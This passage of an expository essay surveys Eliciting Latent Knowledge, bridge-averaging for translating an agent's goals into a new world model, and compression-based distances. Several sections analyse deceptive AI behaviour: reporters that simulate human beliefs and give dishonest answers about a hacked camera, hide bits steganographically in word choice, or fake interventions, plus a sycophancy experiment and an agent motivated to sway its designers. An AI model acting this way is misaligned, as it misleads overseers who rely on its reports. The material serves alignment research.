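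Penalizing computation is more promising. A translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is happening, while a simulator needs separate computation to run inference in the human's model. The penalty fails if the human's reasoning takes little computation on all the training questions, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could prevent that.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it reads. A reporter that simulates human judgment seems to need the finished video, which the predictor computes last. But suppose a robber first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the robber takes it, so the reporter can give the dishonest answer after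 reading less of the computation.

### The best compression may encode human beliefs

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions, which drew 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, one winning approach, proposed by Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and others, was to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version has to be just large enough to answer a chosen set of questions, in the hope that it will keep the facts about the vault and lose the details of the video that a simulator needs.

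The counterexample is a compressor that first simulates the human to work out which answers they would consider possible after watching the video, then uses the shortest code for their beliefs. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions, and the person is certain of 17 answers and considers the other three independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The code then needs only three bits to specify all 20 answers, but it cannot express the truth if the person is wrong about one of the 17.

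Such a code is shorter than one that keeps the predictor's own facts, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to the person. It also passes the test of not revealing the video, because nobody can recover more from it than the answers imply. Minimising description length therefore selects the wrong compression here, for the same reason it would select c*.

The Alignment Research Center is less sure that a real compressor could do this. The most direct method is to list every world that the person considers possible, which is far too slow. A practical compressor would have to approximate that method, and the Center expects the best one to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. Such a reporter would be hard to test, because honest answers to some questions would not guarantee honest answers to others.

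### Routing prediction through human concepts

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a proposal to make the predictor's accuracy depend on truthful answers from the reporter. In *ELK contest submission*, the predictor gets information about the world only through the reporter's answers to questions in human terms. A simulator's answers contain only what a person would infer. If some training videos can't be predicted well without more information than that, the predictor makes fewer errors with a direct translator. This resembles the two-part code, in which a bad bridge leaves a longer residual.

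The reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. The proposal penalizes long, unpredictable or unnatural answers to discourage this. The Alignment Research Center describes a version that is harder to prevent, in which the reporter hides the message in its choice among worlds that the person considers possible. With 1,024 equally plausible worlds, the choice carries ten bits, and every answer can sound natural and fit with the others. The answers might be about the far side of the moon, or about whether someone has hacked the camera.

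A related proposal lets the predictor delegate some of its work to a second AI that reasons within the human's model. The predictor could get useful work from this helper by translating honestly into that model, or by describing an imaginary computer in the corner of the room that is running whatever calculation the predictor needs. In the second case, the helper would work out the result, but its picture of the room would be almost unrelated to the real room.

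The bottleneck may also make predictions worse, since human concepts leave out much of what the AI knows. The hope behind the proposal is that a summary in human terms will usually be enough. If it isn't, developers will be tempted to use a predictor without the bottleneck.

### Maps that respect change

Christiano also considered requiring the map to respect changes in the world. Near REAL′ are histories in which the cat sits somewhere else. Near FAKE′ are histories in which the hack is slightly different or leaves a visible flaw. The intended map sends neighbours to neighbours, while c* jumps from "cat" to "hacked camera" as soon as the flaw becomes visible. For a change t, such as turning the camera a little, one could require

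c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)),

where f′ and f apply the change in the AI's model and the human's. Changing and then translating should give the same result as translating and then changing.

The corridor shows how much this can achieve. Take the ten-state version, with the card that fools the sensor. One map ignores the card and sends each cell where M23 sends it. The other, which we can call the sensor map, does the same while the card is down but sends every state with the card up to old cell 4, as someone who trusted the sensor would. Applying the earlier two-part code to the steps and readings gives these residuals. (The old model has no action for raising the card, so describing that action takes the same number of bits with either map.)

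| | M23, ignoring the card | Sensor map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong transitions out of 20 | 4 | 7 |
| Bits for transitions | 48.6 | 62.9 |
| Wrong readings out of 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Bits for readings | 15.2 | 3.5 |
| Total | 63.8 | 66.4 |

The sensor map wins easily on readings alone but loses overall, because a step left with the card up ought to lead from old cell 4 to old cell 3, and the sensor map still places the agent in old cell 4. A residual that covers how the world changes can therefore count against a simulator. But the margin is only 2.6 bits, and another reasonable code might reverse it.

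The calculation also requires a table of what every step does in the new model. Christiano could not find a way to learn such relationships inside an AI's state space without using c* to carry them over from the human's model. Continuity is no easier to define in that state space. The Alignment Research Center notes that a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, in which case inserting the word "not" would barely alter the sentence while greatly changing the world it describes.

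Abram Demski's contest entry tests the reporter by intervention. It makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters one of the reporter's answers, reruns the rest of the prediction, and asks a person whether the other answers still make sense. A bad reporter can pass by treating one small part of the state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration into a hypothetical and simulates a human answering questions about it. Altering the signal requires a smaller change to the state than altering the facts about the diamond, so the smallest-change rule selects the intervention whose effects the reporter can fake.

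### Making observation harder to simulate

One could instead make the wrong map longer. The simulator has to model everything people observe, so if other AIs kept designing more sophisticated sensors, simulating the observations might eventually take more bits than specifying c. Christiano thinks this could work, but he is doubtful. People would need to know what the new sensors' readings meant, and if only an AI understood the readings, people would again depend on its translation. The new sensors might also just be smaller cameras, whose readings a simulator could predict without becoming much more complex.

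It would also be odd to need more sensors to get information the AI already has. If the AI has correctly predicted that a hacked camera will show a cat, the information is in its state, and the only difficulty is extracting it.

### Interpretations that fit too easily

Even a learning process that rejected human simulators could choose a bad translation. Rewarding a reporter for agreeing with people's labels rewards any interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes those labels true. When people translate between two languages, speakers of both can point out mistakes, but a predictor provides no such check when a reporter treats its variable for eggs as the one for diamonds.

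Suppose the predictor has 1,000 on–off variables and people have labelled 20 cases. There are about five million rules that combine two of the variables. If the variables and labels behave like unrelated coin tosses, each rule has about a one in a million chance of fitting all 20 labels, so we expect about five useless rules to fit perfectly. Counting bits rules them out, because naming one rule out of five million takes about 22 bits, while listing the labels takes only 20. With 40 labels, almost certainly no useless rule would fit perfectly.

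Logic gives a way to construct a rule that any number of labels would fail to exclude. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes all of them true. A reporter could work out what a person would say and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes it true. This would technically be a translation, but it would repeat every human mistake. Excluding it requires a condition on how the interpretation fits the predictor's workings, in addition to the condition that the resulting sentences be true.

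### What training produces

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two theorems about training on feedback. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the conditions change. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

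If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a direct translator needs a list of exceptions about 800 bits long, while a simulator reproduces the mistakes without one. The translator therefore has the shorter total only if its description, not counting the list, is more than about 800 bits shorter than the simulator's.

Friedl and colleagues' second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce either the simulator or an honest agent. A method that prefers short descriptions is not indifferent, so the theorem doesn't determine which agent it produces. That depends on which agent takes fewer bits to describe. They also assume that the human and the AI use the same variables, which leaves a translator little to translate. It would need more bits if the variables differed.

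Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and suggest that this can help a model ignore scattered errors in its feedback. It does not help with errors that follow a simple rule, such as rewarding agreement with the user. To address these, they propose describing the evaluator in each training prompt, then describing a better evaluator when people use the model.

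In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the evaluator was swayed. Accepting a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, so a model given no description of the evaluator could earn as much by always agreeing as by judging correctly. Harris and colleagues described the evaluator to the model during training, then specified one that could not be swayed. The rate of wrongly accepted answers was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without descriptions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%, although three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

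The Alignment Research Center considered labelling each piece of feedback by the quality of the evaluator, but objected that the simplest way to fit such data is to model the process that produced it. Such a model may behave badly when given a quality that never occurred. Six successful runs show that it need not behave badly. But the model in those runs could already add one-digit numbers, and so can people, so the experiment does not show what happens with facts that no evaluator could have checked.

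Other experiments try to read a model's state directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one network to describe a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally, in words. A second network reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the two networks are trained together to make the reconstruction close to the original. Many contest entries had proposed a similar method, in which a reporter's answers help another AI guess the predictor's activations.

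The descriptions can contain knowledge that the model does not normally report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked a model to identify hidden attributes of texts, such as an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the essay itself.

It is harder to show that the describing network reads the activation instead of guessing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports earlier findings that the conversation transcript was enough to solve existing tests, and that the describing network often reported its own knowledge. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of this wider problem, in which the reporter computes its own answer without using the predictor.

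A fair test needs a fact that is in the activations but not in the transcript. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how each model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases. This is better evidence of direct reading, but the researchers could check the result because they knew each word. Nobody can check it that way when the AI understands something that people do not.

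It may be possible to detect a hacked camera without translation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding an explanation of why the predictor normally expects the diamond to stay in view, then checking whether that explanation also applies to a new prediction. In the corridor, "right end" would normally come from the agent's position, so a reading that came from the card would count as an anomaly even without a bridge.

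Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the idea is mostly set aside for now. The researcher's best guess is that certain kinds of compression, inspired by Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication, are the way to describe the structure inside a network. If so, the method would have to deal with sophistication's dependence on the reference machine.

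## Averaging over bridges instead of choosing one

When several bridges have similar lengths, or the shortest one may be wrong, an agent does not have to stake its goal on any one of them. It can keep them all and average the utilities they give. Write T(f) for a bridge's total length, the bits for the map plus the bits for the residual. The weight of the bridge is

w(f) = 2^(−T(f)) / Σ 2^(−T(g)),

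where the sum runs over all the bridges g under consideration, and the translated utility of a new state is

U′(s) = Σ w(f) · U(f(s)).

A bridge that is one bit shorter than another gets twice the weight. Choosing the shortest bridge uses only the order of the lengths, but averaging also uses the gaps between them. Averaging makes the extra assumption that f's probability of being the right bridge is proportional to 2^(−T(f)).

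*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes a similar average for agents whose designers cannot write down the right goal. Such an agent has many candidate utility functions and weights each by its Bayesian probability (*Value learning*). The agent can learn any initially unknown utility function if its designers specify what counts as evidence about it. The bridge mixture instead gets its candidates by composing one known utility function with many maps, and takes its starting weights from a code.

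### The corridor with all four maps

In the code that lists errors separately for each table, M23 and M34 are 0.15 bits shorter than M12 and M45. They get weights of 50/190 ≈ 0.263 each, and the other two get 45/190 ≈ 0.237 each. The table gives the average utility of every new cell when the goal is to stand in one particular old cell.

| Goal | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
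| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0.237 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 0.763 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.763 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.237 | 1 |

Using the mixture, an agent that wants the right end goes to new cell 5, just as it would using M23 alone. If it wants old cell 2, M23 alone gives new cells 2 and 3 the same score, so the agent might stop in the middle cell. The mixture gives a higher score to new cell 2, which three of the four maps send to old cell 2.

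Averaging is also less sensitive to the choice of code. Whether M23 or M45 was shorter depended on the corridor code, but the mixtures under all three codes lead to the same actions.

| How the code locates wrong entries | Weight of M23 and of M34 | Weight of M12 and of M45 | New cell 4, goal "right end" | New cell 2, goal "old cell 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set for each table | 0.263 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.763 |
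| One entry at a time | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| One set across both tables | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Under every code, new cell 5 scores 1 for the first goal and the middle cell scores 0.5 for the second. So when bridges nearly tie, the choice of code has little effect on the average, even though it can change which bridge is shortest. But changing one bridge's total by c bits multiplies its weight relative to the others by up to 2^c, so a machine rigged to shift one total by a thousand bits can still give almost all the weight to one map.

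The advantage of averaging grows with the number of near-ties. In the corridor that went from a million cells to a million and one, a million maps each merge one pair of neighbours. If they have equal weights, any map the agent picks has only a millionth of the total weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes the same objection to following only your favourite moral theory, since you may have less than 1% confidence in it. The mixture gives a definite answer without picking a map. If the goal is old cell 100,000, new cell 100,000 scores about 0.9 and its right-hand neighbour about 0.1.

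Constant maps do no harm in the mixture either. The map f₀, which sends every new cell to old cell 2, adds the same amount to every state's average utility. Giving f₀ half the weight would halve the differences between states but leave their order unchanged.

A wrong map that depends on the state is more dangerous. In the ten-state corridor with the card that fools the sensor, the map that ignores the card is about 2.6 bits shorter than the sensor map. If these are the only two candidates, the map that ignores the card gets a weight of 0.86 and the sensor map gets 0.14. Lifting the card at the left end then scores 0.14, while standing in cell 5 scores 1 because both maps count it as the right end.

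If we swap the two weights, cell 5 still scores highest, but lifting the card now scores 0.86. Lifting the card takes one step, compared with four to reach cell 5, so an agent that lost 6% of the value with each step of delay would lift the card and stop there. Averaging helps when the agent can reach a state in a few steps that scores well under both maps.

### De Blanc's split column as an average

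The first table of this section is a probabilistic bridge, because each column gives a distribution over old cells. Averaging utilities over deterministic maps gives the same result as composing the old utility function with this one bridge.

De Blanc's fitted bridge has the same form. An equal mixture of M23 and M34 splits the middle cell 0.5 to 0.5 and sends every other cell to one place, which is almost exactly what his search found. His bridge leaves out M12 and M45, and including them would have worsened its sensor predictions because the bridge would sometimes have predicted an end reading in a cell that reads "neither".

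But his numbers are the best settings for prediction, while the mixture's weights represent uncertainty about the right map. The two interpretations can give different results when a goal concerns more than one moment. Suppose the agent wants to visit both old cell 2 and old cell 3, and it stands in the middle cell for two steps. If the split is a fresh coin toss at each step, the agent succeeds half the time. If one of the four maps is right and the agent doesn't know which, it always fails, because the middle cell counts as the same old cell both times. For such goals, the agent has to value each whole history under one map at a time, then average over the maps.

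De Blanc expected that a practical agent would also be uncertain about the new model. It might have a probability distribution over many ontologies, with its utility function translated into all of them before it was turned on. Averaging over bridges would also account for uncertainty about the translation into each ontology.

### What averaging guarantees for predictions

The mathematical case for mixtures is strong when the task is prediction. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) compares a mixture with a predictor that, at each step, uses the forecast of the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description. Error is measured as the squared difference between the true and predicted probability of each possible next symbol, summed over all symbols and all time steps. If the true hypothesis has weight w, Solomonoff's theorem bounds the mixture's expected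 total error by ln(1/w). For the two-part predictor, the paper proves a bound of 21/w.

For a true hypothesis that takes 20 bits to state, w is 2⁻²⁰. The mixture's total error is then at most about 14, while the bound for the shortest hypothesis is about 22 million.

One of their examples, with a million equally weighted hypotheses, shows that the difference is not just a weakness of the proof. It uses a variant that looks for the best hypothesis separately for each possible next digit. Under the true hypothesis, the sequence consists of 1s for ever. Under each of the others, the 1s change to 0s at a different step. At almost every one of the first million steps, one surviving hypothesis predicts that the change will come now, and it has the same weight as the true one. The variant therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability nearly a million times, for a total error of about 500,000. The mixture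 takes into account how many surviving hypotheses predict each digit, and its total error stays below 1.3.

In another of their examples, which uses biased coins, tiny errors also add up to a large total, but they do so slowly, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. They also note that the mixture often takes more computation. Both methods are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities only if the true distribution is among the hypotheses.

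### When every hypothesis is wrong

An old model used through a bridge without corrections is usually wrong about the new world, so it does not meet this condition. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford show that both averaging and choosing the shortest hypothesis can then fail, no matter how much data there is.

Their construction has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Suppose the good one mislabels 20% of examples at random. The bad ones label the easy 30% of examples correctly and guess on the rest, so each is wrong 35% of the time. After 10,000 examples, the good classifier has about 2,000 errors, which take about 7,200 bits to list. One of the first 2^7,000 or so bad classifiers probably guesses right on all 7,000 hard examples. Naming it takes about 7,000 bits and leaves no errors to list, so its total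 is shorter. More data does not help, because both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples. The full Bayesian average fails too, because bad classifiers that fit the data by chance dominate it.

Grünwald and Langford also give a rule that does converge to the best error rate. It adds √((ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m) to a classifier's observed error rate, where P is the classifier's prior probability and m is the number of examples. In the example, if the good classifier has a short description, it scores about 0.22 and the lucky one about 0.49, so the rule picks the good one.

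Grünwald and Roos report that later work found the same inconsistency in ordinary linear regression. Even with finitely many sub-models, MDL may choose very bad ones until the sample is quite large. One repair, the Safe Bayesian algorithm, raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power that the algorithm learns from the data.

Four maps are too few for Grünwald and Langford's construction, but a mixture of uncorrected maps can still strongly favor one map for no good reason. Suppose the agent tosses a coin for each step. M23 wrongly predicts every step between new cells 2 and 3, and M34 wrongly predicts every step between 3 and 4. Each time the agent leaves the middle cell to the left and comes back, M23's code length grows by about eight bits more than M34's, on average. Each trip to the right has the opposite effect.

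The difference between their totals therefore follows a random walk. After 10,000 steps it is typically about 300 bits, so one map gets practically all the weight, and the coin flips determine which one.

### Weights that evidence cannot move

Correcting the tables removes these errors, but all four maps then make identical predictions, so observations cannot change the weights, which are still 0.263 and 0.237 after a million steps.

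The convergence theorems do not apply to the choice between these maps. They guarantee that forecasts approach the truth, and all four maps already give perfect forecasts. The maps differ in which new cell counts as old cell 2, which affects the agent's utilities but not its forecasts. Observations therefore never change the starting weights, so the choice of code affects the agent's values permanently.

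Statisticians call a parameter nonidentified if data cannot distinguish its possible values. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, notes that Bayesian results can then be highly sensitive to the prior. However, Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that data can inform such a parameter indirectly if the prior links it to something the data do reveal.

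For example, the agent might believe that the cell missing from its old model is a recent addition to the building, and that recent additions have cleaner floors. Suppose it sees that new cell 4 has the cleanest floor, and it considers this twice as likely under M34 and M45 as under the other two maps. Their combined weight then rises from a half to two thirds. A code that uses only the tables of movements and readings doesn't link floor cleanliness to the maps, so someone has to supply that link. Dewey's designers must supply the same kind of information when they specify what counts as evidence about the goal.

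If the evidence comes from people, the agent may have a reason to influence it. Suppose the designers' answer determines which bridge to use, and an agent that wants to reach the right end is in new cell 4. Persuading them to answer "M45" would save it a step. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes when such an incentive arises and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

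### Comparing utilities across bridges

Averaging over bridges avoids a well-known difficulty with averaging over moral theories. Averaging a theory that forbids killing with one that counts lives requires saying how bad a forbidden killing is on the second theory's scale, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Every bridge uses the old utility function, so the gap in utility between two old states is the same under each.

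This advantage disappears if the agent averages over separately written utility functions. One candidate might assign utilities of 0 and 1, while another assigns 0 and 1,000. The second would then dominate the average unless there were a justified way to put both on a common scale.

Even on a shared scale, a very unlikely bridge can dominate the average. Suppose an agent wants as many diamonds as possible, and one bridge maps each grain of sand to an old state with 10²⁰ diamonds. If this bridge's total is 40 bits longer than the best one's, its relative weight is about 10⁻¹². Each grain still adds about 90 million diamonds to the average, so the agent might make sand instead of diamonds.

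*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a general result of this kind for agents that give every computable environment some probability. If a computable utility function depends on the agent's perceptions and has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. These probabilities shrink at a computable rate as descriptions get longer, but the largest utilities that short programs can produce grow faster than any computable function. The theorem does not cover goals about states of the world, although de Blanc suggests it might extend to other kinds of utility function. The same imbalance can arise if any program can serve as a bridge into an infinite old model.

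The simplest remedy is to bound the utility function. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, in its setting, expected utility converges for a computable utility function exactly when the function is bounded. Any utility function on the four-cell corridor is bounded because there are only four states. For other goals, a bound can distort the agent's choices. If the value of saving lives levels off, the agent may prefer a chance p of saving some large number of lives to a chance 0.99p of saving any larger number.

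Convergence does not guarantee a best policy either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function under which the agent should act at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. The utility function has to be continuous to rule this out.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines similar replies for averages over moral theories, including limits on value, departures from risk neutrality and normalization. The agent could also ignore every bridge below some small weight, but the result would depend on how finely it divides the possibilities. In the million-cell corridor, a cut-off of one in 100,000 would discard every map that merges a pair of neighbours.

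### Safe choices and cautious rules

An average can also favour a state that is not the best under any single bridge. Suppose old cell 2 is worth 10, old cell 4 is worth 9, and the others are worth nothing. New cell 5 is worth 9 under all four bridges, while new cell 2 averages 7.6 and the middle cell averages 5. The agent therefore goes to new cell 5, although under each bridge some other cell is worth 10.

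The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case by Frank Jackson in which this is clearly the sensible choice. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first would partly relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, even though one of the others would certainly work better.

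In the corridor, the agent gives up one unit of utility each time it plays safe, and it cannot learn which cell is worth 10 by walking. But the mixture gives it a reason to ask, because an answer that settled which map is right would be worth one unit to it. An agent using M23 alone already believes that new cell 2 is worth 10, so it sees nothing to gain from asking.

When the goal is old cell 2, choosing the state with the best worst case doesn't help, because every new cell scores 0 under at least one of the four maps. A cautious agent could instead average each state's scores over the maps, using each code's weights in turn, and choose the state whose lowest average is highest. Across the three corridor codes, the lowest average is 0.667 for new cell 2 and 0.5 for the middle cell, so the agent would choose new cell 2.

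Caution about weights can lead to inconsistent decisions once observations bear on the weights. Lim gives the example of a policy whose effect in a study population is equally likely to be −2 or 2. Its effect in the target population may differ by up to 1, and the decision-maker believes the expected effect there is zero. Before the study, the worst-case expected effect of approving the policy is therefore zero.

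If the study reveals which value is correct, the worst-case expected effect becomes 1 after a good result and −3 after a bad one, for an average of −1. But none of the decision-maker's initial beliefs allows both figures, because an expected effect of −3 after a bad result requires one of 3 after a good result. If the only options are always approving and always rejecting, the decision-maker could approve before the study but would have to reject when judging by the average of these later worst cases. Lim concludes that people should take the worst case after seeing data only if their set of priors has a particular structure. Roughly, the set must allow any belief it permits after one result to be combined with any belief it permits after another.

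## Measuring distance with real compressors

Choosing a bridge and averaging over bridges both require code lengths. The corridor's code lengths could be counted by hand, but those of a one-megabyte world model cannot, and no program computes K. The usual substitute for K is the length of the output from a file compressor such as gzip. If x compresses to C(x) bits, the compressed file and the decompressor together make a program that prints x, so K(x) is at most C(x) plus a constant.

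### From shortest programs to file sizes

A compressor has no setting for "given y", but we can get the conditional lengths by subtraction. Write xy for x followed by y. Describing both strings takes about as many bits as describing one and then the other given the first, so, up to logarithmic terms,

K(y|x) ≈ K(xy) − K(x) and K(x|y) ≈ K(xy) − K(y).

The larger of the two is the one that subtracts the smaller complexity. Vitányi and colleagues put this into the numerator of the normalized information distance and replace K with C throughout. The result is the normalized compression distance:

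NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose an old model compresses to 40 KB, a new one to 60 KB, and the two joined to 70 KB. Their distance is (70 − 40)/60 = 0.5. If the models had nothing in common, the joined file would take about 100 KB and the distance would be 1.

The same three sizes also give the one-way lengths. The new model adds 70 − 40 = 30 KB to the old one, while the old model adds 70 − 60 = 10 KB to the new one, a quarter of the old model's 40 KB. For an agent with an old goal, that quarter is a better guide than NCD, which uses the 30 KB.

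One-way lengths have their own use in classifying texts, as Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) describe in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*. A program joins all the training texts in each class into one file, appends the new text to each file, and picks the class whose compressed file grows least.

### What the compressor must satisfy

Not every compressor gives a sensible distance. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi call a compressor normal if it meets four conditions to within a multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the longest string involved.

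| Condition | Consequence for the distance |
|---|---|
| C(xx) = C(x) | A file is at distance 0 from itself |
| C(xy) ≥ C(x) | No distance is negative |
| C(xy) = C(yx) | The order of the files does not matter |
| C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz) | The triangle inequality holds |

"Clustering by Compression" proves that if a compressor meets certain conditions, such as compressing xx to about the same length as x, the normalized compression distance (NCD) behaves as a distance between 0 and 1, with errors of order (log n)/n for strings of up to n bits. In the paper's experiments, gzip and bzip2 sometimes gave values above 1.

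Cilibrasi and Vitanyi computed the distance between every pair of files in a collection and arranged the files in a tree. For the mitochondrial DNA of 24 species, the tree matched the accepted biology. For 36 pieces of music, 12 each of pop, jazz and classical, it put six in the wrong group. The program used no knowledge of genetics or music.

The method also could not single out the resemblance the user cared about. When it clustered English translations of works by Russian authors, the groups partly followed the translators. In a related experiment with translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it classified English as a Romance language because so much of English vocabulary comes from French and Latin.

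### An error that nobody can bound

No approximation from above or from below stays close to the ideal distance, so we cannot in general find out how far NCD is from it. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009) proved an early version of this result in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*. For approximations from above, their version ruled out only those with errors within (log n)/n for strings of length n.

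The method that approximates K from above does not work for the normalized distance, because K also appears in the denominator, where a lower estimate raises the ratio.

A real compressor can greatly overestimate the ideal distance. Suppose one file is a megabyte of random bytes, and a second is a copy with its bits flipped wherever a short pseudo-random number program prints a 1. Anyone with that program can convert either file into the other, so the ideal distance is almost 0. But gzip looks only for repeated strings of bytes and finds none, so the distance it gives is about 1.

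A better compressor does not necessarily give a better distance either. If an improved program reduced the compressed sizes of the three files in the example from 40, 60 and 70 KB to 30, 50 and 65 KB, the distance would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi warn that such a change could move NCD away from the ideal value, though they did not notice this in their own experiments.

### Files longer than the window

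In practice, compressors most often fail the first condition, C(xx) = C(x). For example, gzip searches for repetitions only in the last 32 KB. If x is 10 KB of random bytes, gzip finds the repetition, so xx compresses to about 10 KB and the distance from x to itself is close to 0. If x is 40 KB of random bytes, the second copy starts 40 KB after the first, which is too far back for gzip to search. The joined file then takes 80 KB, and the distance is (80 − 40)/40 = 1.

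*Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega, 2005) analyses this error for several compressors and advises checking that the files fit the window. For bzip2 the limit is about 450 KB.

Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, measured how much this matters by assigning 500 malicious Android programs, some as large as 15 MB, to one of four families according to the nearest of four reference files. With bzip2, accuracy was 29.8%, little better than guessing. When Borbely chose reference files under 200 KB, accuracy rose to 75.4%. Cutting each program and reference file into chunks and placing similar chunks side by side before compressing raised bzip2's accuracy on the original task to 52.2%.

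### Classifying text with gzip

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues drew wide attention to the method by classifying texts with gzip, NCD and a nearest-neighbour rule. They reported that it was competitive with BERT, a neural language model, when labelled examples were few. The published scores were too high because the evaluation counted an answer as correct if either of the text's two nearest neighbours had the right label.

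Hurwitz and colleagues' 2026 comparison reports more modest results. With ten labelled examples per class of news story, the best compression method classified 51.3% correctly and the best conventional baseline 50.9%. With the full training set, the figures were 90.6% and 92.7%. Compression had a much larger advantage on malware, where it classified 70.2% correctly with five examples per family, compared with 43.6% for the baseline.

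How two files are combined can matter more than which compressor is used. For images of handwritten digits, adding the two images pixel by pixel instead of writing one after the other raised accuracy from 27% to 85%. Images written one after the other give the compressor little to reuse, whereas adding them puts corresponding strokes in the same place.

### Language models as compressors

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Arithmetic coding converts these probabilities into code lengths and writes the text as a compressed file, which a receiver with the same model can decode. Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. According to VentureBeat's *LLMs are surprisingly great at compressing images and audio, DeepMind researchers find*, they showed that language models could match and sometimes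 beat widely used compression algorithms.

Neural methods hold the record for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The leading entry as of September 2026, fx2-cmix-transformer, reduces it to about 97 MB, compared with about 323 MB for gzip. Both figures include the program's size, as a two-part code requires.

Many comparisons of compressors leave out the size of the model. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) compares RWKV, a small language model with 169 million parameters, with ordinary compressors on three collections of text. The table gives compressed size, excluding the size of the model, as a fraction of original size.

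| | AG News | 20News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 0.785 | 0.593 | 0.824 |
| lzma | 1.070 | 0.685 | 1.115 |
| RWKV | 0.248 | 0.204 | 0.248 |
| Classification with RWKV distances, compared with gzip | Better | About the same | Worse |

At two bytes per parameter, RWKV takes up about 338 MB, so it would have to compress about 630 MB of news before its total, including the model, was smaller than gzip's.

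Even without that charge, shorter files did not reliably give better distances. RWKV, a language model, compressed AG News and DBpedia equally well, but it classified one more accurately than gzip did and the other less accurately. GPT-2 and OPT showed the same pattern. lzma made many short texts longer, yet it classified them about as well as gzip did.

Hurwitz and colleagues suggest in their 2026 survey that a language model is worse at detecting what two unrelated texts share because the joined texts look unlike anything in its training data. The distance may also miss similarities because a trained model has already learned what most English texts have in common. That shared structure takes few bits in either text, so it hardly affects the distance. Two world models that both contain ordinary physics could lose most of their measured resemblance in the same way.

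Language models are also poor compressors of some kinds of data. Haddadi and Teahan, in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, tested LLaMA-3.2-1B on eight languages and found that traditional methods did considerably better, especially outside English. The model also compressed unstructured English data up to twofold less effectively than plain English. This suggests that it would compress world models poorly, since they are more likely to be stored as tables than as prose. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Waiting to Decompress*, point out that language models are also very slow compressors and that recent papers have left out running times.

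### Comparing two world models

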